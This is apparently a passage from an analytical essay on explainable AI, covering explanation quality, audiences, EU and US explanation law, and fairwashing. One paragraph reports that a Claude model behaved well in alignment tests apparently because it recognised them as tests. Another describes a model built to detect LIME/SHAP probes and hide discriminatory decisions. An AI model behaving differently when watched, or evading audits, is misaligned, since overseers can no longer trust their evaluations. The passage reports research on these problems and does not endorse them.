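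This is strong evidence that explanations can improve decisions, but much weaker evidence that they told people why the model classified a post as it did. The training rewarded any wording that moved readers towards the correct label, whether or not it gave the model's actual reasons. The untrained model tended to point out signs of human authorship even in AI-written posts. After training, 81% of the explanations for AI-written posts pointed to features that people associate with AI, while no other method reached 40%. These explanations may have taught readers what to look for or hinted at the answer.

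No group in the trial saw only the model's verdict. Since language models are good at this task, the label "AI-written" alone might have raised accuracy more than any list. Shu and colleagues deliberately left verdicts out to guide readers' attention without deciding for them, but that choice has no justification if only the number of correct decisions counts.

### When a false explanation scores full marks

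The biopsy case shows that a false explanation can improve decisions as much as a true one. Suppose a network flags exactly the 30 suspicious scans, but physicians distrust it and still score 0.52. The hospital then adds a sentence to every flag saying that the network detected an enlarged heart. This convinces the physicians to follow every flag, and their score rises to 0.59. The explanation's behavioural value is 0.07, the most that any explanation could add, even if the network was responding to a mark left by a portable scanner and not to the heart at all.

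This case is consistent with Guo and colleagues' view that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for helping people. They can also reply that the hospital has other decisions to make, such as whether to use the network at a second site with different scanners. The false explanation about enlarged hearts suggests that the network should work there, whereas the true explanation about the scanner mark would have warned the hospital against using it. A false explanation may improve one decision, but it is unlikely to improve every decision that depends on how the network works.

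The reply works only if somebody thinks of the second decision and tests it. It also makes an explanation's value depend on the list of tasks, and even on the scores within one task. If skipping the biopsy scored 0.9 instead of 0.5 because the procedure was dangerous, a biopsy would be worth performing only on patients with more than a 90% chance of disease. A suspicious scan indicates an 80% chance, so the same scan, read equally well, would be worth nothing, and so would any explanation that helped physicians read it.

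Guo and colleagues partly address disagreements about the scores. They calculate a signal's value at every threshold where someone might switch from one action to the other, and report the lowest value. If one signal does at least as well as another at every threshold, it is more informative whatever the scores are. However, this covers only disagreements about the consequences of a fixed question, such as whether the patient has the disease. It can't show that the hospital should also have asked about the scanners.

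### Choosing the means for an end

Some philosophers see this dependence on purpose as the right starting point. In *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Buchholz (2022) notes that researchers disagree about what to explain, to whom, how and why. He treats how to explain as a choice of means that depends on the other three. On his account, a method is suitable if it serves the given topic, person and goal, so LIME can't be good or bad in general. He draws on means-end epistemology, the view that it is rational to use different methods for different aims in acquiring knowledge.

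Buchholz's account is broader than a count of correct decisions, because understanding how a network works can itself be the goal. A false story about enlarged hearts would serve that goal poorly, however many decisions about biopsies it improved. But the account doesn't specify which goals people ought to have. If a hospital's only goal is to get physicians to follow the network, any explanation that achieves this counts as a good one under the account.

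Mechanistic interpretability has seen a similar change of emphasis. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had largely stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now measures progress with *proxy tasks*, which have checkable results and stand in for problems the researchers expect with future models.

Much of this came from the team's experience with sparse autoencoders. In 2024 it tried to make them reconstruct a network's activations more accurately from a few features. The scores improved, but nobody could say how low the error had to be before the features would be useful for anything. The team learned more by testing the features on tasks. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on them would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The features were good, though,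 at revealing things that researchers hadn't thought to look for.

Google DeepMind's main example of success is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had stopped misbehaving in Anthropic's alignment tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Researchers found a pattern of activations associated with that recognition, and when they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They had only a very incomplete understanding of the model, and the pattern came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. The post acknowledges that in work of this kind it is difficult to show that the behaviour changed because the model no longer recognised the test, and not as a side effect of altering its activations, and the 8% figure alone doesn't show this.

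The post also warns that researchers who try too hard to do well on a proxy task may solve only that task. For example, a lie detector could get a perfect score by catching models that write "I should lie now" and still miss every strategic deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues against judging interpretability by a chosen downstream measure at all. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said beforehand what their theories would be useful for. Another replied that most progress comes from modest, incremental work.

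The proxy tasks that best meet these objections are ones that people can't solve without understanding the network. Google DeepMind cites an exercise in which some researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others had to find it. Another task is to predict the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from behaving deceptively. The bank could ask the compliance officer which parts of its two-unit network to remove so that the network stops refusing applicants with young accounts. An explanation that mentions only one of the units would fail this test.

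## What different audiences should be able to do with an explanation

The compliance officer needs to know which units to remove from the network, but a list of units is no use to the refused applicant, who can't remove them. In 2022, Rune Nyrup and Diana Robinson developed this observation into a position called *explanatory pragmatism*, with medical AI as their main case. On their account, explaining a system means giving a particular audience the information they need to draw the inferences that matter for their purposes. A network may therefore be explainable to its developer but not to a patient whose scan it analyzed.

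Judging an explanation by whether it serves its purpose leaves open whose purposes count when people want different things. Specifying what a particular recipient should be able to do with the explanation is fairer and easier to check. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, lists developers, auditors, oversight boards, analysts and clients among the audiences for explanations in finance, and concludes that no single explanation suits them all.

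### Five people and one refusal

| Audience | Question | What they must be able to do | What serves them | How a well-fitting surrogate can fail them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Why did the bank refuse me, and what can I do? | Contest the refusal or change the outcome | The data used, the deciding factors and a change that would lead to approval | It names a factor that makes no difference in this case |
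| Loan officer | Should I follow the network here? | Rely on it or override it | Its record with similar applicants, and what it doesn't know about this one | It copies the network's mistakes |
| Developer | What produces this behaviour? | Repair it | Causes in the network or its training data | It identifies nothing that anyone can fix |
| Auditor | Does the network do what the bank claims? | Test the claim | Access to the network and a claim precise enough to refute | Its average score hides errors about a small group |
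| Regulator | Is this lawful, and what must the bank put right? | Enforce the rules | A documented claim that the bank must stand by | The bank can disown it as an approximation |

Suppose the applicant has two credit cards, one 18 months old with a €6,000 limit and one 4 months old with a €4,000 limit, and owes €3,000 in total. The average age of the accounts is 11 months and the debt ratio is 30%. The bank says the network would have approved the same application with an average age of 14 months. The applicant can reach that average by waiting three months. Closing the newer card would raise the average to 18 months at once, but it would also cut the available credit to €6,000 and raise the debt ratio to 50%, which might cause another refusal. Górski distinguishes a counterfactual, which describes a different input, from *actionable recourse*, which tells the person what to do. His example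 of recourse is cancelling credit cards, which could hurt this applicant's chances.

To contest the refusal, the applicant may need to know about facts that nobody can change. Górski points out that someone who discovers they were refused because of their age can use that in legal proceedings. A program that searches only for changes within the applicant's power would leave age out. The applicant also needs to see the data, because a file containing somebody else's late payments is grounds for a challenge whatever the network does with it. The bank's two-condition rule helps with neither task. It predicts approval for anyone with a debt ratio of 30% and no late payments, so it gives this applicant no reason for the refusal.

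Suppose the network refuses a loan to an applicant who arrived from another country a year ago, and it never received the applicant's long, clean credit history from there. "Young accounts" may be the true reason for the refusal, but the loan officer needs to know how often people in this position repay. She can't learn that from a surrogate, because it approximates the network's decisions rather than borrowers' behavior. Górski compares her to a Polish judge, who isn't bound by an expert's opinion and can't justify a judgment merely by saying that an expert decided. He also describes Dutch childcare benefits cases in which public authorities relied on opaque risk assessments because the "computer said so", and families suffered discrimination.

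Developers can work with much less reliable explanations than the other four audiences because they can test a lead and drop it if it is wrong, whereas a refused applicant who acts on a false lead may lose months. For example, LIME's list of words from newsgroup posts was useful to a developer even if some coefficients were unstable, because anyone with the training data could check how often "Posting" appeared in it.

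Auditors have the most reason to distrust a fidelity score. Suppose 500 of 10,000 applicants have surnames common in one ethnic minority, and the network refuses them all because of their names. A surrogate that doesn't use surnames but matches the network on everyone else has a fidelity of at least 95%, higher than the two-condition rule's 90%. Yet it doesn't show the discrimination the auditor is looking for.

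A regulator needs a specific claim to hold the bank to. Mukundan and colleagues propose a *Validity Case*, a document in which an institution states the claim it makes about people, the evidence for that claim and the limits within which it applies. The document also specifies what follows if the justification fails, such as narrowing the permitted use or reconsidering the decisions already made. A bank that has written "young accounts predict default among recent arrivals" would face these consequences if the claim turned out to be wrong. If it had handed over a surrogate instead, it could always reply that the surrogate was only approximate.

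In a hospital, the patient and physician correspond to the loan applicant and loan officer. Patients have to decide whether to consent to treatment, so they need to know how certain the diagnosis is and what happens if they wait. Unlike applicants, they seldom want to contest the diagnosis. A physician who doubts the network can often order another test, whereas a loan officer can't find out in advance whether someone will repay. An explanation can therefore help a physician simply by showing when another test is worthwhile, though experiments on whether explanations improve such decisions have had mixed results.

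### What European law requires

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When a company makes such a decision because a contract requires it or the person consented, Article 22(3) lets the person ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, in the non-binding preamble, so lawyers argued for years about whether people had a right to one. According to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), many scholars also doubted that such a right would be effective, partly because so many automated decisions fall outside these rules.

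In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score from an outside agency counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. This narrowed one gap in the rules on automated decisions, because a bank can't avoid them just by buying its scores elsewhere.

The CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025) settled much of the argument about explanations. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, indicated that her credit was very good, so it explained a different result from the one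 that led to the refusal.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court proposed that the company disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated with the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so she could check the company's account.

The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. It ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must make clear which of her data it used, and it can't refuse because the calculation is too complicated. If the real assessment differed from the one it had described, it must explain the difference. The judges wrote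 that the purpose of the explanation is to let people contest the decision effectively.

A surrogate that gets the same answers from different inputs than the system used doesn't seem to fit the words "actually applied", although the judgment doesn't discuss surrogates. The CJEU suggested that the Austrian court might accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the data had been different, which is a counterfactual explanation. The applicant could use such a statement, but it doesn't quite describe a procedure.

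The judgment also gives the customer less opportunity to check the explanation than the expert wanted. The Austrian court had warned that the right would be worthless if companies could give false information without anyone noticing. The CJEU didn't adopt the expert's list. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU held that a country may not exclude access as a rule whenever it would reveal a trade secret, as Austrian law had done.

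Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, also lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of a system's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the European Commission's consolidated text, this right covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR rules, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could cover a refusal by a loan officer who considered the network's estimate but made the decision herself.

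Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date, but it covers only systems listed in Annex III. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments the EU published in July 2026 (official text on EUR-Lex), the rules that classify those systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, from the European leasing federation Leaseurope, notes that systems that assess creditworthiness are high-risk. The wording does not settle whether an applicant refused credit in December 2026 can rely on Article 86. The applicant could argue that a place on the list is enough, and the bank could reply that no listed system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

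The amendments also exempt operators of most high-risk systems that were on the market before the new date, unless the systems' design changes significantly afterwards. On its face, this lets a bank avoid Article 86 by keeping an old network unchanged.

Article 86 also applies only to the extent that no other EU law provides the same right. Górski argues that it does not apply to consumer lending at all, because Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive already entitles consumers to a clear and comprehensible explanation of how the lender assessed them. Automated processing only has to be "involved" in the assessment for that right to apply, and the explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision. But the words "to the extent" may mean that Article 86 still covers whatever the directive omits. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc,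 a Dutch research programme, Article 86 is likely to have limited practical impact next to the GDPR.

Patients get even less from Article 86. It doesn't cover systems that count as high-risk under Annex I, which usually includes diagnostic programs because EU law regulates them as medical devices. The GDPR right may not help either if a physician really makes the decision.

### What American law requires

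In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, including the principal ones. A lender may not simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. The rule applies whether a person or a program made the decision.

An accurate formula would not satisfy this rule, because it doesn't show which factors counted most against the applicant. But the rule requires less than an applicant might want. Its official interpretation suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it lets a lender write "length of residence" without saying whether the residence was too short. The notice doesn't have to tell the applicant what would lead to an approval.

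The interpretation also accepts more than one way to pick the reasons when a lender uses a credit score. The lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose the bank used a simple scorecard:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
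| Age of accounts | 20 | 35 | 32 |
| Debt ratio | 30 | 38 | 50 |
| Number of accounts | 15 | 25 | 30 |
| Late payments | 40 | 40 | 42 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant lost the most points on the age of accounts (15) and the number of accounts (10). Compared with all applicants, the biggest losses were on the debt ratio (20) and the number of accounts (15). If the bank gives two reasons, the age of the accounts is one of them under the first comparison but not under the second. Both lists come from the same exact formula, without a surrogate.

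People outside the EU and the United States may have no comparable right to an explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares the EU with India and concludes that no such right exists in India.

### When the bank benefits from the wrong explanation

A bank that wants to hide its penalty on young accounts could choose to compare the applicant with all applicants. With a neural network and a post hoc explanation, it has far more freedom, because it can also choose the method, the neighbourhood, the reference data and the number of terms. Many incompatible explanations may fit equally well, so requiring a good fit would not stop the bank from sending the one it likes best.

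In 2019, Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues showed that readable rules can closely imitate an unfair model while looking fairer than it is. They called the practice *fairwashing*. A year later, Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited the way LIME and SHAP test a model on variants of an input, which often look unlike any real case. They built a model that detected these variants and applied a harmless rule to them, but based its decisions about real people on a sensitive attribute such as race. The explanations from LIME and SHAP then largely described the harmless rule.

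Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck, Eric Raidl and Ulrike von Luxburg argued in 2022 that post hoc explanations can't achieve their legal purpose in *adversarial* situations, where the explainer and the recipient have opposing interests, as a bank and a refused applicant often do. Such explanations depend on choices that have no uniquely right answer, so the applicant can't prove that the bank made the wrong ones. Letting outsiders query the model would make the bank's explanation unnecessary, because they could test the model for discrimination directly.

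The argument is strong against importance scores, which a recipient can hardly check. It is weaker against counterfactuals, because a court can have the altered application run through the network, so the bank can't safely send a false one. The bank can still choose which of several true counterfactuals to send, so it could mention account age and leave out a surname.

The Dun & Bradstreet case supports this reply. The customer had no access to the model, but the company had told her that her credit was very good, which plainly didn't fit the refusal. The bad explanation helped her because it committed the company to a specific claim. Customers can't rely on that kind of luck, since a more careful company would have sent an explanation that matched the refusal.

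An explanation can still help an auditor who is able to query the model. A model with 200 inputs has 19,900 pairs of inputs, and discrimination may depend on any of those pairs. Even a partisan explanation can suggest where to start, provided the auditor also tests what it leaves out. A regulator could also set the explanation method and the reference group in advance for every bank. The choice would still be somewhat arbitrary, but banks could not make it after seeing which applicants they had refused.

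### Testing, validation and readable models

Some critics think people often need something other than an explanation. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in 2017 that people harmed by an algorithm usually want action, and that outside audits of its inputs and outputs may protect them better than explanations would. In medicine, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that current methods can't reliably explain individual decisions, and recommended thorough validation instead. The philosopher Alex John London had pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades because they had good evidence that it worked, even though they didn't know how.

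Mukundan and colleagues describe a medical case in which validation succeeds. In 2016, Gulshan and colleagues tested a program that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina, and its results agreed closely with ophthalmologists' judgements. The disease also has a clinical definition and visible signs, which give good reason to think that the photographs contain what the program is supposed to detect. This validation does not require knowing how the program calculates its results. But it supports only the claim that the program detects the disease in such photographs. A clinic that wants to use the program to decide on treatment needs further evidence.

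Validation is harder for loans because a bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, whereas ophthalmologists can grade every photograph, whatever the program's answer. If the network refuses 3,000 of 10,000 applicants, the bank has outcomes for at most 7,000, and it can learn little from them about whether the refusals were right. Mukundan and colleagues raise the same problem about hiring, where employers mainly observe the performance of people they hired. The bank could lend to a random sample of the people its network would refuse and see how many repay. It would lose money on some of these loans, but it would learn more about the refusals than it could from any explanation of the network.

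An applicant with a right to contest a decision needs information about that decision, which even a perfectly designed trial wouldn't provide. If their file contains another person's late payments, hearing that the network is right 95% of the time doesn't help them contest the decision.

Górski argues that customers should receive a justification instead of a technical explanation. It would set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and connect them in an argument the customer can follow. He cites European guidelines under which companies should disclose the categories of data, why they are pertinent, how the company built its profile and how it used the profile in the decision. An applicant could dispute each of these. But the justification doesn't reveal how the model works, so even a sound one can conceal that a surname decided the matter. He reports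 that courts in the United States accepted the secrecy of COMPAS where the decision had a separate rationale. Whether such a rationale is enough depends on somebody else being able to test the score.

For data like the bank's, Rudin's advice to use a readable model avoids much of the trouble. The applicant can add up the points on the scorecard and check the total, which nobody can do with a surrogate. According to Górski, banks already tend to prefer simple models that are accurate enough, but use the readability mainly to improve the models, not to inform customers. The bank could still produce two lists of reasons from the scorecard, but if it publishes the whole card, applicants can see what each list omits. X-rays are less suited to this approach because a single pixel has no plain meaning, so hospitals have to rely more on validation and on physicians who can order another test.

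A readable rule can also be a bad one. If the bank refused everyone whose accounts were less than a year old on average, the applicant from abroad would learn the exact reason from the letter, with no surrogate or hidden factor. They could still object that recent arrivals aren't necessarily poor risks, and the bank would need evidence of how such people repay to answer them.
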